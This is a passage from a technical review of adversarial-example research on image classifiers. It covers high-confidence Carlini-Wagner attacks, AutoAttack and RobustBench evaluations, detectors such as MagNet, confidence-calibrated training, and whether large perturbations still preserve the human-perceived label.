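| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% | 95.7% | – |
| Carlini-Wagner loss, ordinary | 94.0% | 97.0% | – |
| Carlini-Wagner loss, κ = 50 | 93.9% | 96.4% | 95.7% |

When the attacker had full access to the network, raising κ to 50 lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, or about ten of the 10,000 test images. Increasing the search from 40 steps and one start to 100 steps and 20 starts lowered accuracy by 3.9 points.

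With full access to the model, the κ = 50 row was unlikely to be much lower, even if high-confidence examples could get past adversarial training within the limit. The Carlini-Wagner loss is the same for every κ until the image reaches the boundary, so both attacks follow the same gradients until the model first misclassifies the image. The score counts that misclassification whether or not the attack then increases the logit gap.

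Every image with a confident adversarial example inside the limit also has a marginal one, so a perfect search for marginal mistakes would find every vulnerable image. Suppose the box contains an image x′ that the network misclassifies with a logit gap of 50. The straight line from the original image x to x′ stays inside the box. The true class has the highest logit at x but not at x′, and logits change continuously, so the line must cross the decision boundary. Just past that crossing is a marginal mistake that is closer to x than x′ is.

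The small difference in score at κ = 50 is mild evidence that the ordinary attack wasn't missing mistakes. A much lower score would have meant that it was, perhaps because of gradient masking. The difference doesn't show how confident the network was in the mistakes it made.

The critics' argument has a testable implication for transfer attacks. Raising κ for examples made on the copy lowered the target's accuracy by 0.6 points. This is nearly a test of confidence at constant distance, but the copy was adversarially trained too. If it was about as robust as the target, an attack within the limit would have failed on more than nine images in ten, and κ made no difference to those searches.

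Examples made on the other architecture with κ = 50 lowered the target's accuracy to 95.7%, a slightly smaller drop than one-step FGSM caused. Sharma and Chen's κ = 50 examples, which had no perturbation limit, fooled the released version of this network nearly every time. The distance from the original image seems to explain most of that difference. Mądry and colleagues gave no κ = 50 result for CIFAR-10, where the ordinary Carlini-Wagner loss left 46.8% accuracy and PGD left 45.8%.

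### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A robust accuracy figure is only as good as the attack behind it. If the attack fails to find an adversarial example that exists, the classifier gets credit for robustness it doesn't have. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack (2020) reduces this risk by running four attacks with preset configurations, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists:

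- Auto-PGD, a form of PGD, aimed at any wrong class.
- Auto-PGD aimed at chosen wrong classes, with a loss that divides one difference between logits by another. Multiplying every logit by ten doesn't change this loss.
- FAB, a minimum-distance attack aimed at chosen classes.
- Square, which uses the network's outputs but not its gradients.

An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. This matters because a network can resist one attack and fail against another. In the 2026 paper, a face-recognition network trained with a privacy defence called MID had an accuracy of 88.8% under Square, 16.9% under FAB and 0.9% under each version of Auto-PGD, with ε = 0.031. No image was classified correctly under all four attacks.

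RobustBench ranks published defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper that introduced it, describes a leaderboard based on more than 120 evaluations, to which outside researchers contribute attacks tailored to particular defences. The main CIFAR-10 ranking uses an L∞ limit of 8/255, as Mądry and colleagues did. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still tests at this limit and says AutoAttack is widely considered the most reliable benchmark.

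A defence qualifies for the leaderboard only if it has usable gradients, gives the same output for the same input and doesn't run an optimisation loop when classifying. According to the project's README, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, defences that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much robustness. The README makes an exception for defences with provable guarantees, such as Cohen and colleagues' randomised smoothing. The rules are meant to exclude defences like region voting.

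Confidence does not enter the score at all. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write robust accuracy as

ρ(ε) = (1/N) · Σ 1{ d(x) > ε },

where N is the number of test images and d(x) is the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong about image x. It is zero if the classifier is already wrong. The term in braces is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An image therefore costs the defence one point out of N whether the wrong class leads by 0.1 or by 50 logits. Two classifiers can have the same robust accuracy even if one makes marginal mistakes and the other very confident ones. That difference matters if a system rejects images on which the classifier is unsure, which is the aim of confidence-calibrated training.

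### The leaderboard in 2026

As of April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench at a perturbation limit of 8/255 had a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The entry, from 2024, is a network adversarially trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. It classified 93.68% of clean images correctly, so attacks within the limit can make it misclassify about another 20% of the test images.

The table shows some of the other entries, including several that regularise the boundary in different ways.

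| Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Control of how the boundary moves during training, with 10 million synthetic images | 93.69% | 63.89% |
| Penalty that makes the loss more linear near images | 86.28% | 52.84% |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Direct maximisation of distance to the boundary | 84.36% | 41.44% |
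| Penalty on curvature | 83.11% | 38.50% |
| Manifold regularisation | 90.84% | 1.35% |
| Jacobian regularisation, which acts on the network's input gradients | 93.79% | 0.26% |
| None | 94.78% | 0.00% |

Boundary regularisation therefore includes methods that provide substantial robustness at this limit and methods that provide almost none. The failures in the last rows before the undefended network did not depend on high-confidence examples, because any misclassification counted. Mądry and colleagues' entry scores 44.04%, only 1.8 points below the 45.8% they reported, although the two figures may come from slightly different copies of the network.

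These scores also partly show how far the boundaries have moved. In L∞, the nearest mistake the attacks could find was more than 8/255 away for most test images on the leading network, but within 8/255 for most on Mądry and colleagues' network. The true boundary may be nearer than the mistakes the attacks found, but not farther, because the attacks can miss smaller changes.

Further attacks have lowered several entries' scores. The runner-up scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but fell to 73.10% under an attack that replaced a troublesome step in the network with a smoother approximation when computing gradients. Another defence dropped from 71.28% to 64.20% when the attacker added examples transferred from the network the defence was built on. A search with full access to the defence could in principle have found those examples, so its failure to do so suggests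 gradient masking. A third defence scored 18.50% under AutoAttack but 7.40% after more restarts.

In September 2026, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues reported a higher figure of 76.63% (± 0.76 points) at 8/255 in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*. Their network passes the image through layers of coupled oscillators and is trained without adversarial examples. Because the oscillators start in random states, they used a version of AutoAttack for randomised defences, which averages gradients over 20 runs of the network. They say the result is not directly comparable with the RobustBench scores.

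Habibi and colleagues also ran gradient-free attacks, transfer attacks and longer PGD searches to check for gradient masking, but the result still needs outside testing before anyone treats it as a record. When they increased the dimension of each oscillator from two to four, clean accuracy improved but robust accuracy fell sharply. They take this as evidence that robustness depends on a narrow range of oscillator behaviour. It might also mean that the attacks work much better on one version than the other.

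### Past the trained distance

Mądry and colleagues plotted their networks' accuracy at other values of ε without retraining. Accuracy at smaller values was equal or higher, as expected. Just past the limit used in training, the MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply, while the CIFAR-10 network's declined more gradually.

They suggest that the MNIST network had learned filters tuned to the exact value of ε. Galloway and colleagues report that 29 of the 32 filters in the first layer were almost entirely zero, and the other three each had a single non-zero weight. The layer therefore did little more than scale each pixel and apply a threshold. For example, a unit that computes max(0, x − 0.3) returns zero for any black pixel that an attacker has raised by up to 0.3. If the attacker raises it by 0.35, the unit passes 0.05 to the next layer, and this can happen all over the background at once.

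Thresholding is a sensible way to classify MNIST digits under this limit, because nearly every pixel starts close to 0 or 1. But it relies on this peculiarity of the dataset and doesn't help with photographs. Galloway and colleagues also see it as a problem for Mądry and colleagues' advice to use larger networks, because this network left most of its first layer unused.

The filters affected the L2 results too. PGD couldn't find adversarial examples for the MNIST network even with an L2 limit of 4.5. Mądry and colleagues took this as significant resistance in an early version of their paper, but withdrew that interpretation in a later one. Changes of this size can alter the digit itself, and an attack that uses only the network's decisions found adversarial examples with much smaller perturbations. Mądry and colleagues think the thresholds masked the gradients that PGD uses. The network was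 still more robust in L2 than an ordinary one.

This correction gives some reason to worry about the L∞ results on MNIST, which also rely mainly on gradients. However, Galloway and colleagues, who are critical of Mądry and colleagues' defence, describe it as the only uncertified defence at a major 2018 conference whose claims held under full access, citing a review from that year by Athalye and colleagues.

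On CIFAR-10, accuracy also falls quickly as the limit grows. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that small networks trained with ten-step PGD scored 47.0% against AutoAttack at 8/255, 33.3% at 12/255, 22.3% at 16/255 and 11.5% at 32/255, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

### Weight decay and shifted images

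Galloway and colleagues object more broadly that adversarial training assumes the attacker follows the same rules as the defender. They argue for regularising the whole model instead, for example with weight decay. They tested this on logistic regression with MNIST 3s and 7s. They initialised the weights to the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, which gives the untilted boundary in Tanay and Griffin's account, and then trained with weight decay.

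Adding adversarial examples to this model's training hardly improved its robustness. Among versions with low-precision weights, a 3-bit model trained on adversarial examples had the highest clean accuracy but was also the most vulnerable. Galloway and colleagues explain that the best solution ignores background pixels completely, and that simple adversarial training interferes with learning to ignore them.

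These results may not carry over to harder problems. A straight boundary separates 3s from 7s almost perfectly, and Galloway and colleagues knew in advance roughly what a good one looked like. Nobody has such a starting point for CIFAR-10. Galloway and colleagues also acknowledge that the standard architectures are very fragile under strong weight decay.

They had more success attacking Mądry and colleagues' networks directly. They added the same constant, which could exceed 0.3, to every pixel and kept the result within the valid range. The adversarially trained networks were more sensitive to this than undefended ones. To a person, the change looks mostly like a different background colour. The attack uses no gradients or boundary search and isn't designed to produce confident mistakes. An attacker who can exceed the perturbation limit used in training may therefore not need a high κ.

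Galloway and colleagues call this weakness a blind spot. The blind-spot attack first applies such a shift, replacing the image x with αx + β, where α scales the contrast and β shifts the brightness. If the classifier still labels the new image correctly, the attacker then runs an ordinary search for a small adversarial change to it.

With α = 0.7 and β = 0.15, black pixels in an MNIST image become 0.15 and white pixels become 0.85. The digit is still easy to read, but a further change of 0.3 can raise the background to 0.45 and lower the ink to 0.55. This reduces the contrast to 0.1, whereas the same change to the original image would have left 0.4. The new image may also lie far from any training image, in which case adversarial training never removed any adversarial examples within 0.3 of it.

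Whether this attack breaks the defence depends on whether one measures distance from the original image or the scaled one. The final image is within 0.3 of the scaled image but may be 0.45 from the original, so it doesn't contradict a claim of robustness around the original. A defender could also argue that the limit should shrink with the contrast, to 0.21 here. The attack does show that robustness around test images needn't extend to slightly altered versions of them that the classifier also labels correctly.

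### Measuring the distance instead of fixing it

A minimum-distance attack gives a distance d(x) for each image. Sorting these distances gives the robustness curve, which shows robust accuracy at every ε. The area under the curve, up to the point where accuracy reaches zero, is the average distance to the nearest mistake.

Plotting accuracy against the perturbation limit can change which of two defences looks better. Suppose the nearest mistake is 9/255 away from every image on one network, while on another it is 4/255 away from half of the images and 20/255 away from the rest. At a limit of 8/255, the first network scores 100% and the second scores 50%. At 12/255, the first scores 0% and the second still scores 50%. The second network also has the larger average distance to the nearest mistake, at 12/255 against 9/255.

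*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) uses such curves to test attacks. Its benchmark, AttackBench, compared 102 attacks on nine networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with the same limit on passes through the network for each attack. It combines the best results from all attacks into one curve and scores each attack by how close its own curve comes to the combined one.

Scores depended heavily on the choice of software. On CIFAR-10, one library's version of Auto-PGD scored 90.9%, while another's scored 26%. A researcher who used the second could greatly overestimate a defence's robustness. AttackBench also keeps the best adversarial example an attack finds, even if it isn't the attack's final output. Doing this would have avoided the misleadingly low success rates in He and colleagues' κ = 40 tests.

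Scionis and colleagues extended this approach to defences by combining minimum-distance attacks into ensembles and testing them on 13 defences for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 in L2 and on up to 10 in L∞. In L2, they used 4,000 passes, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. Where an ensemble finds smaller changes than AutoAttack, the boundary is closer to the input than people had thought.

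They also found that rankings based on AutoAttack change a lot when ε moves away from the value RobustBench uses. In L2 on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places, and in L∞ on ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two. Scionis and colleagues propose ranking each defence by the gap between its accuracy curve and the highest accuracy any tested defence achieves at each ε. This removes the need to choose a single ε, but a defence's score then depends on which others are in the comparison.

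None of these evaluations requires the classifier to be confident in its mistake. A defence that moves the boundary slightly gets credit only for that small change. The evaluations therefore already account for the critics' complaint that some defences stop only marginal examples, provided that the attack targets the defended classifier and its search works. Where gradients are masked or missing, as with region voting, attacking an underlying network with a high κ can still help find mistakes that a minimum-distance attack would miss.

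### What a test should promise

Mądry and colleagues regard the limit as part of the defence's definition. A defender has to specify which attacks the model should resist before anyone can check whether it does. A failure at a larger distance is therefore outside the defence's stated scope. Mądry and colleagues chose L∞ boxes as a rough measure of whether two images look alike, and they call better measures of visual similarity an important direction for future research.

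In *Wild Patterns* (2018), Biggio and Roli argue that an attacker will maximise confidence within whatever perturbation budget is available, so a test should show how accuracy falls as the budget grows. Cinà and colleagues cite their work as a source for robustness curves.

The two views overlap. PGD already maximises the loss within a perturbation limit, which usually favours confident mistakes, and Mądry and colleagues plotted accuracy at several values of ε. The disagreement is mainly over whether accuracy at a single ε is enough to judge a defence. A single value can mislead, as with the MNIST network, whose accuracy at ε = 0.3 does not indicate the drop just above it.

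When the attacker has full access to the model, the curve doesn't depend on maximising confidence. Confidence can matter in a transfer attack, so a defender worried about transfer should test high-confidence examples at each budget and compare the result with the full-access curve.

A curve also needs a sensible end point. At a limit of 0.5, any image can be turned uniform grey, so keeping the original label is no longer desirable. If people start to disagree about an image's label well below that limit, a classifier will get a larger area under the curve by keeping labels that no longer fit the altered images.

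## Tests of defences that reject suspicious inputs

A classifier can also refuse to label an input. If boundary regularisation leaves adversarial examples further from the clean images, a second check might catch them, as the second output of Wang and colleagues' network was meant to do. The detection rate of such a defence is the share of adversarial images it rejects, and its false positive rate is the share of clean images it rejects. The detection rate means little without the false positive rate, because a detector that rejects every input has a detection rate of 100%.

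### Ten detectors and the role of κ

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner attacked ten detectors from seven papers. They considered an attacker who doesn't know the detector exists, one who knows the method but has to train a copy, and one with full access. With full access, they got past every detector, mostly by changing the loss function rather than by raising κ.

Gong and colleagues' detector shows how. It is a separate network D that returns a positive logit for images it judges adversarial. Carlini and Wagner merged it with the N-class classifier by adding one more class, whose logit is

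(Z_D(x) + 1) · max_j Z(x)_j.

The merged network's extra class has the largest logit when the detector D's logit is positive, and one of the original classes does when D's logit is negative. An ordinary attack on the merged network therefore finds images that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts. On MNIST, the detector had caught 98% of adversarial examples from an attacker who didn't know about it. The attack on the merged network always succeeded, and the average L2 distance rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

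Raising κ made the difference in two of the tests, neither of which gave the attacker full access. One involved a detector by Metzen and colleagues, which reads the classifier's inner layers. Carlini and Wagner trained two copies on separate halves of the data, attacked one and submitted the examples to the other. Low-confidence examples got past the second copy 84% of the time. High-confidence examples got past it 98% of the time, with 28% more distortion. (They give these figures for MNIST, although their other tests of this detector use CIFAR-10.)

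The other test was of a defence that blurs each image by averaging every 3 by 3 block of pixels before classifying it. Blurring corrected 80% of the κ = 0 examples made on the unblurred network. High-confidence examples could survive blurring, but only with three times the distortion. An attacker with full access can avoid this extra distortion, because blurring is equivalent to adding a layer to the network. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the network with this layer included, the average distortion was no larger than without the defence.

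The detector that was hardest to evade classifies each image many times with different random parts of the network switched off, and rejects the image if the outputs vary too much. Carlini and Wagner's first full-access attack failed, with 60% of the examples still detected. They then looked for examples that many of these randomly thinned networks all classified as the target class, much as OptMargin looks for examples that are also misclassified at 20 nearby points. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. It raised the average L2 distance from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST and about fivefold on CIFAR-10, where the changes were still imperceptible.

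Detectors can rate adversarial examples as normal. One of the ten detectors estimated how likely an image's internal features were, given the training images of the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, it scored 80% of adversarial examples as more likely than the original images.

### MagNet

Meng and Chen's *MagNet* (2017) uses autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce natural images, to defend against adversarial examples both far from and close to natural images. It rejects any image that an autoencoder reproduces poorly, which should catch the distant examples. It replaces every accepted image with an autoencoder's version before classifying it, which should undo the small changes in the closer ones.

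When the attacker was unaware of the defence, MagNet worked at every confidence level Meng and Chen tried. They made Carlini-Wagner examples on MNIST with κ from 0 to 40, and it rejected or correctly classified over 99% of them at each value. The same range of κ had been enough to defeat defensive distillation and Wang and colleagues' first output.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, defeated it with κ = 1. Their attacker knew the classifier and the type of defence but not the defender's autoencoders, so they trained 32 of their own. They minimised

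‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · Σ_j max( max_{i≠t} Z(R_j(x′))_i − Z(R_j(x′))_t , −κ ) + d · Σ_j max( D_j(x′) − τ_j , 0 ),

where R_j(x′) is the image as autoencoder j reproduces it, D_j(x′) is its reconstruction error and τ_j is the rejection threshold. The first sum asks for the wrong label after every reconstruction, and the second asks every detector to accept the image. They set their own thresholds to reject 1% of clean images, while the defender's rejected 0.1%, so an example that passed their detectors had some room to spare.

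The attack succeeded on 99% of MNIST images and every CIFAR-10 image. The average L2 distance rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. The extra distance helped because the attacker used it to fool many copies of the defence. Attacking the undefended classifier with a larger κ also adds distance, but the objective for that attack does not penalise changes that the autoencoder reproduces badly.

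*On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that attacks based on the L1 norm can get past MagNet without any knowledge of the defence, although the original Carlini-Wagner attack fails under the same condition. Sharma and Chen had likewise found that concentrating the change in fewer pixels helped attacks succeed against a PGD-trained network.

### Confidence as a sign of correctness

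A simpler detector, which needs no extra network, rejects an input if the classifier's largest softmax probability is below a threshold. This would stop marginal adversarial examples but accept confident ones, so it seems especially poorly suited to high-κ attacks. On an ordinary network with ten classes, κ = 6.8 guarantees the target class a probability of at least 99%.

Wu, Jang and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training*, argue that multi-step adversarial training changes this. They call a network (p, q, δ)-separated if

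Pr[ some x′ within δ of x has F(x′)_{y′} ≥ p for some wrong class y′ ] ≤ q,

where the probability is over images x drawn from the data. Confident mistakes, meaning those with a probability of at least p, then exist near no more than a share q of images.

Adversarial training minimises the average worst-case loss, which bounds q. If a wrong class has a probability of at least p, the true class has at most 1 − p, so the cross-entropy loss is at least −ln(1 − p). Call the average worst-case loss V. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with average V can reach a level a in at most a share V/a of cases. Hence

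q ≤ V / (−ln(1 − p)).

With V = 0.5, the bound allows mistakes near at most 72% of images, but mistakes to which the network assigns 90% probability near at most 22%, and 99% probability near at most 11%. Within the training limit, this is the opposite of what Wang and colleagues said about boundary regularisation. An imperfectly trained network may still have many marginal adversarial examples, but the loss penalises confident ones much more heavily.

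The bound alone doesn't make a threshold useful, because the network must also be confident when it is right. The bound also doesn't cover images outside the limit. V is the average over new images, which can be much higher than the training loss.

Wu and colleagues tested the idea on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. They took 1,000 test images that the network classified correctly and ran PGD towards each wrong class, with 10 random starts and 100 steps, to maximise that class's probability. They kept the most confident mistake for each image. The table gives the share of images for which a mistake remained, at different L∞ limits on the 0-to-1 scale.

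| Limit | No rejection | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.95 | Threshold 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 11% | 2.2% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.015 | 14% | 5.4% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| 0.020 | 21.7% | 14.7% | 9% | 3.8% |
| 0.030 | 34.7% | 29.7% | 26.8% | 16.0% |

Confidence therefore separated right from wrong predictions well at small limits and poorly at the limit used in training. A threshold of 0.90 also rejected 10 to 13% of the clean images, all of which the network had classified correctly, and a threshold of 0.99 rejected about a quarter. The threshold was useless on a network without adversarial training. Even at the smallest limit, 98.9% of images could be altered so that the network gave a wrong class a probability above 0.99.

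Another of their experiments underestimated how many images have high-confidence mistakes nearby. Using a modified Carlini-Wagner attack at a limit of 0.030, they found mistakes with a probability of at least 0.9 near 26 of 300 test images, or 8.7%. They inferred, with 90% statistical confidence, that such mistakes exist near at most 18.7% of images. But the PGD attack in the table found them near 29.7% at the same limit and threshold, so the Carlini-Wagner attack must have missed many. The statistical margin accounts for the choice of images but not for mistakes the attack fails to find.

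The bound implies that a rate of 29.7% corresponds to an average worst-case loss of at least 0.68 on these test images. This is about thirty times the 0.0218 that Mądry and colleagues reported for attacked training images. The failure to generalise that lowers robust accuracy therefore also undermines the threshold.

Wu and colleagues suggest that requiring confident, correct predictions throughout such a large box is too strict. They would prefer to train models to make such predictions in a smaller neighbourhood, perhaps 0.01, and to have low confidence outside it.

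A network can be confident in the right answer for poor reasons. In *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use "high-confidence" for images altered to make the true class more probable, the reverse of an attack. They found that these changes often shift the network's attention from the object to the background. They use the images to guide adversarial training, not to test rejection, but the finding is a reason to be cautious about treating confidence as evidence that the network has recognised the object.

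### Attacking a confidence threshold

An attack used to test a threshold must target the quantity the threshold checks. Minimum-distance examples are a poor test because almost any threshold rejects them. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) note in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* that Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot (2019) instead evaluated confidence-based detectors with targeted attacks that maximise confidence.

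An attacker defeats a threshold τ if some image within the perturbation limit gives a wrong class a probability of at least τ. If any such image exists, the one with the highest wrong-class probability is among them. This is true for every τ, so a perfect maximum-confidence search determines which thresholds an attacker can defeat.

Unlike the maximum-confidence attack, ordinary PGD is designed only to lower the true class's probability, regardless of how the rest is divided among the wrong classes. Suppose one altered image gives the true class 2% and two wrong classes 49% each, while another gives the true class 20% and one wrong class 80%. The first image scores better under PGD's objective, but a confidence threshold of 0.6 would reject it. The second would pass that threshold, and it scores better under the maximum-confidence attack's objective.

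### Training for low confidence

Stutz and colleagues train the network to lose confidence as an image moves away from the data, broadly as Wu and colleagues had proposed. Half of each training batch consists of clean images with their usual labels. For each image in the other half, the method

1. finds the change δ, within an L∞ limit of ε, that gives some wrong class the highest probability;
2. computes a weight λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))^ρ, with ρ = 10;
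3. sets the target to λ times the correct label plus (1 − λ) times the uniform distribution over all K classes;
4. trains the network towards that target with the cross-entropy loss.

With ten classes and a change of a tenth of ε, λ is 0.35 and the target gives the true class a probability of 41%. At half of ε, λ is about 0.001 and the target is almost uniform. The network therefore learns to be confident very close to natural images and unsure across most of the box. Stutz and colleagues expect it to stay unsure outside the box too, because a uniform output is easier to extend to unfamiliar regions than a confident label.

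They also give a toy example in which this avoids a conflict. Two points with different labels lie exactly ε apart, so each is inside the other's box. Ordinary adversarial training trains the classifier to be confident in both labels at the same point, so even the best possible classifier gets the rarer one wrong. The calibrated target at distance ε is uniform, so the clean examples determine the label and the classifier can get both points right.

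At test time, the system rejects an image if its highest probability is below τ. Stutz and colleagues chose τ so that 99% of correctly classified clean images pass, a much stricter requirement than in Wu and colleagues' tests. They let models from ordinary adversarial training reject images in the same way. Their error rate is the share of test images with a misclassified version that passes the threshold, counting only images with at least one version within the limit that passes. Each figure combines the results of up to seven attacks, most of which maximised confidence. In training, both methods used only perturbations within the L∞ limits in the first row.

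| Attack limit (MNIST / CIFAR-10) | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, calibrated | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, as in training (0.3 / 0.03) | 1.7% | 7.4% | 59.9% | 68.4% |
| L∞, larger (0.4 / 0.06) | 100% | 11.9% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| L2 (3 / 2) | 84.8% | 0.3% | 98.3% | 52.2% |
| L1 (18 / 24) | 21.3% | 1.8% | 98.0% | 58.8% |
| Pixels changed (15 / 10) | 13.9% | 14.8% | 72.3% | 23.0% |

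On MNIST, calibrated training removed the sharp drop just past the training limit. On CIFAR-10, it didn't help against larger L∞ changes. Attacks within the training limit already produced mistakes confident enough to pass the threshold for 68.4% of images, so there was little low confidence to extend to larger changes. TRADES, another form of adversarial training, had lower errors at both L∞ limits, 43.5% and 81.0%, but used a network with about ten times as many weights.

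In the other norms, the CIFAR-10 errors fell substantially but were still above 50% for L2 and L1. The calibrated networks succeeded most clearly on images that began as random noise, rejecting all of them, while networks with ordinary adversarial training accepted 100% on MNIST and 72.5% on CIFAR-10. The calibrated CIFAR-10 network also lost less accuracy on clean images, misclassifying 10.1% of them before any rejection, compared with 19.4% for the ordinary adversarially trained network.

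Some of the error rates may be low because the attacks struggled to find mistakes. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the most successful single run of any attack produced an error of 23.6% on the calibrated network, but combining all 84 runs raised it to 39.1%. For a network trained on equal parts clean and adversarial images, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues take the larger gap as a sign that their network is harder to attack. It also means that more searching might find more mistakes, especially since a nearly uniform output gives a gradient search little guidance.

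An attacker who can't produce a confident mistake may still be able to get a legitimate image rejected, and calibrated training makes this easier by design. The measure also doesn't count these rejections as errors, even though a network that labels a perturbed image correctly is more useful than one that rejects it.

### Requiring an input to be near a boundary

A confidence threshold rejects images that are too close to a boundary. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, also reject images that are too far from one. Natural images tend to withstand random noise, yet a gradient attack can change their labels in a few steps. Yu and colleagues use these two properties as a test:

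- Add Gaussian noise to the image and measure how much the class probabilities change. Reject the image if they change a lot.
- Run a gradient attack on the image and count the steps until the label changes. Reject the image if it takes too many.

Like region voting, the noise check should catch minimum-distance examples but miss those deeper inside the wrong region. The step count is meant to catch those deeper examples, so raising κ would make an example easier for it to detect.

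Yu and colleagues attacked their own detector with a sum of four losses: one to cause a misclassification, one to pass the noise check and two to keep the image within about one step of a boundary. With an L∞ limit of 0.1 and a false positive rate of 20%, the detector caught at least 49% of adversarial examples on ImageNet and 37.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with the 20% that random rejection would catch. An earlier detector, Feature Squeezing, caught almost none on ImageNet under similar attacks.

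Yu and colleagues concluded that satisfying one of the two checks makes it harder for an attack to satisfy the other. On ImageNet, with small optimisation steps, the noise check alone caught 58.5% of the PGD examples and the count of steps to a chosen class caught 20.5%. With optimisation steps ten times larger, the noise check caught 6.6% and the step count caught 72.4%. Yu and colleagues advised against using the detector on CIFAR-10, where natural images are less resistant to noise and relatively further from the boundary.

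But natural images pass both checks, so the two requirements can't be incompatible in general. An image just past a flat boundary can meet both. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel value moves a 224 by 224 colour image by about 39 in L2, but by only about 0.1 in any one direction. An image 0.3 past the boundary would therefore keep its label under this noise 99.9% of the time, while a gradient attack would need to move it only 0.3 to change the label. The attacker therefore needs to overshoot the boundary by a moderate amount.

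Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented this detector and twelve other defences. To defeat this detector, they started from an adversarial example with high enough confidence to pass the noise check, then moved it back towards the boundary to reduce the number of steps needed to change its label. Doing this in sequence avoids having to balance four losses in a single search.

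They had already found reasons to doubt the original test. The loss had four terms, and the one that causes the mistake could easily dominate the rest. In one setting, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with the cross-entropy loss but over 32% with a loss based on logits, an unusually large difference. The code turned out to use the raw gradient, whereas L∞ PGD normally uses only its sign. The cross-entropy gradient can shrink by several orders of magnitude when a network is confident, so an attack that follows it unscaled may barely move.

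Tramèr and colleagues also attacked a defence by Yin and colleagues that trains a separate detector for each class. A base classifier picks the label, and the detector for that class accepts or rejects the image. Yin and colleagues' attack raised the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors, although only one of them had to accept. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong class at a time. They used a small κ to push the image just past the base classifier's boundary, then used the rest of the allowed perturbation on that class's detector. A larger κ would have used up more of the perturbation without helping, because the defence does not use the base classifier's confidence. Their attack reduced robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 30% to 11% at a false positive rate of 5%.

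## Human judgements of large perturbations

Attack success rates usually count an altered image as a mistake whenever the classifier's label differs from the original one, which is fair only if the original label still fits. For Cao and Gong, an adversarial example succeeds only if people would still give it the original label and the classifier doesn't. They couldn't check the first condition automatically because nobody can model human perception well enough, so they followed the usual practice of counting the classifier's wrong answers and reporting how much the image was changed.

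Under the same-label condition, a high-confidence result is an error only if people still give the altered image its original label. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a 3 until a defended classifier labels it an 8 with high confidence. If people also see an 8, the classifier is right and the defence hasn't failed. The classifier is wrong if they still see a 3, even if the change exceeds the limit the defence was designed for.

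### Why a norm is a weak substitute

A perturbation limit replaces the same-label condition with an assumption that no change within ε alters what people see. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define the point at which this assumption breaks down for an image x of class y:

ε*(x) = min { ‖δ‖ : O(x + δ) ∉ {y, ⊥} }

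O is the label people would give an image, or ⊥ if they can't label it. ε*(x) is therefore the size of the smallest change that turns image x into a recognisable member of another class. A single ε is safe only if it is below ε*(x) for every test image.

Changes of equal size can look completely different. In an ImageNet example from Tramèr and colleagues, an L2 change of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise with the same norm is imperceptible. A classifier should respond to the pineapple and ignore the noise, so no L2 limit handles both correctly. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that constructing a better distance measure is as hard as solving the classification task itself. If a measure placed every image closer to its own class than to any other, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify everything by nearest neighbour.

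*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports a behavioural experiment in which pixel norms and several more elaborate measures did not match people's judgements of when a difference becomes just noticeable. This is weaker evidence on the same-label condition, because people can notice changes that are much too small to alter the class.

The norm works best as a substitute for human judgement when changes are tiny, as minimum-distance changes on undefended networks usually are. Overshoot makes the changes larger. In the earlier linear example, raising κ from 0 to 8 increased the distance from 1.0 to 3.0. If people start to see the other class after a move of 2.5 in that direction, the network's label is a mistake only for the κ = 0 image. A defence that moves the boundary outwards makes it more likely that people will see the other class, because the image has to move further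 before any overshoot begins.

### Digits that turned into other digits

Cao and Gong attacked region voting on MNIST with κ = 20 and printed the results for ten randomly chosen digits, altering each one towards each of the nine other digits. They reported that a significant number of these 90 images had changed class or become hard to recognise. Their examples include a 2 altered to be read as a 9, a 4 as a 0 and a 9 as a 1.

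The attack's real success rate is therefore below the reported 100%, but the researchers inspected the images themselves and gave no count, so nobody can calculate by how much. The correction may be smaller for the version that tuned κ for each image, because it changed the digits less.

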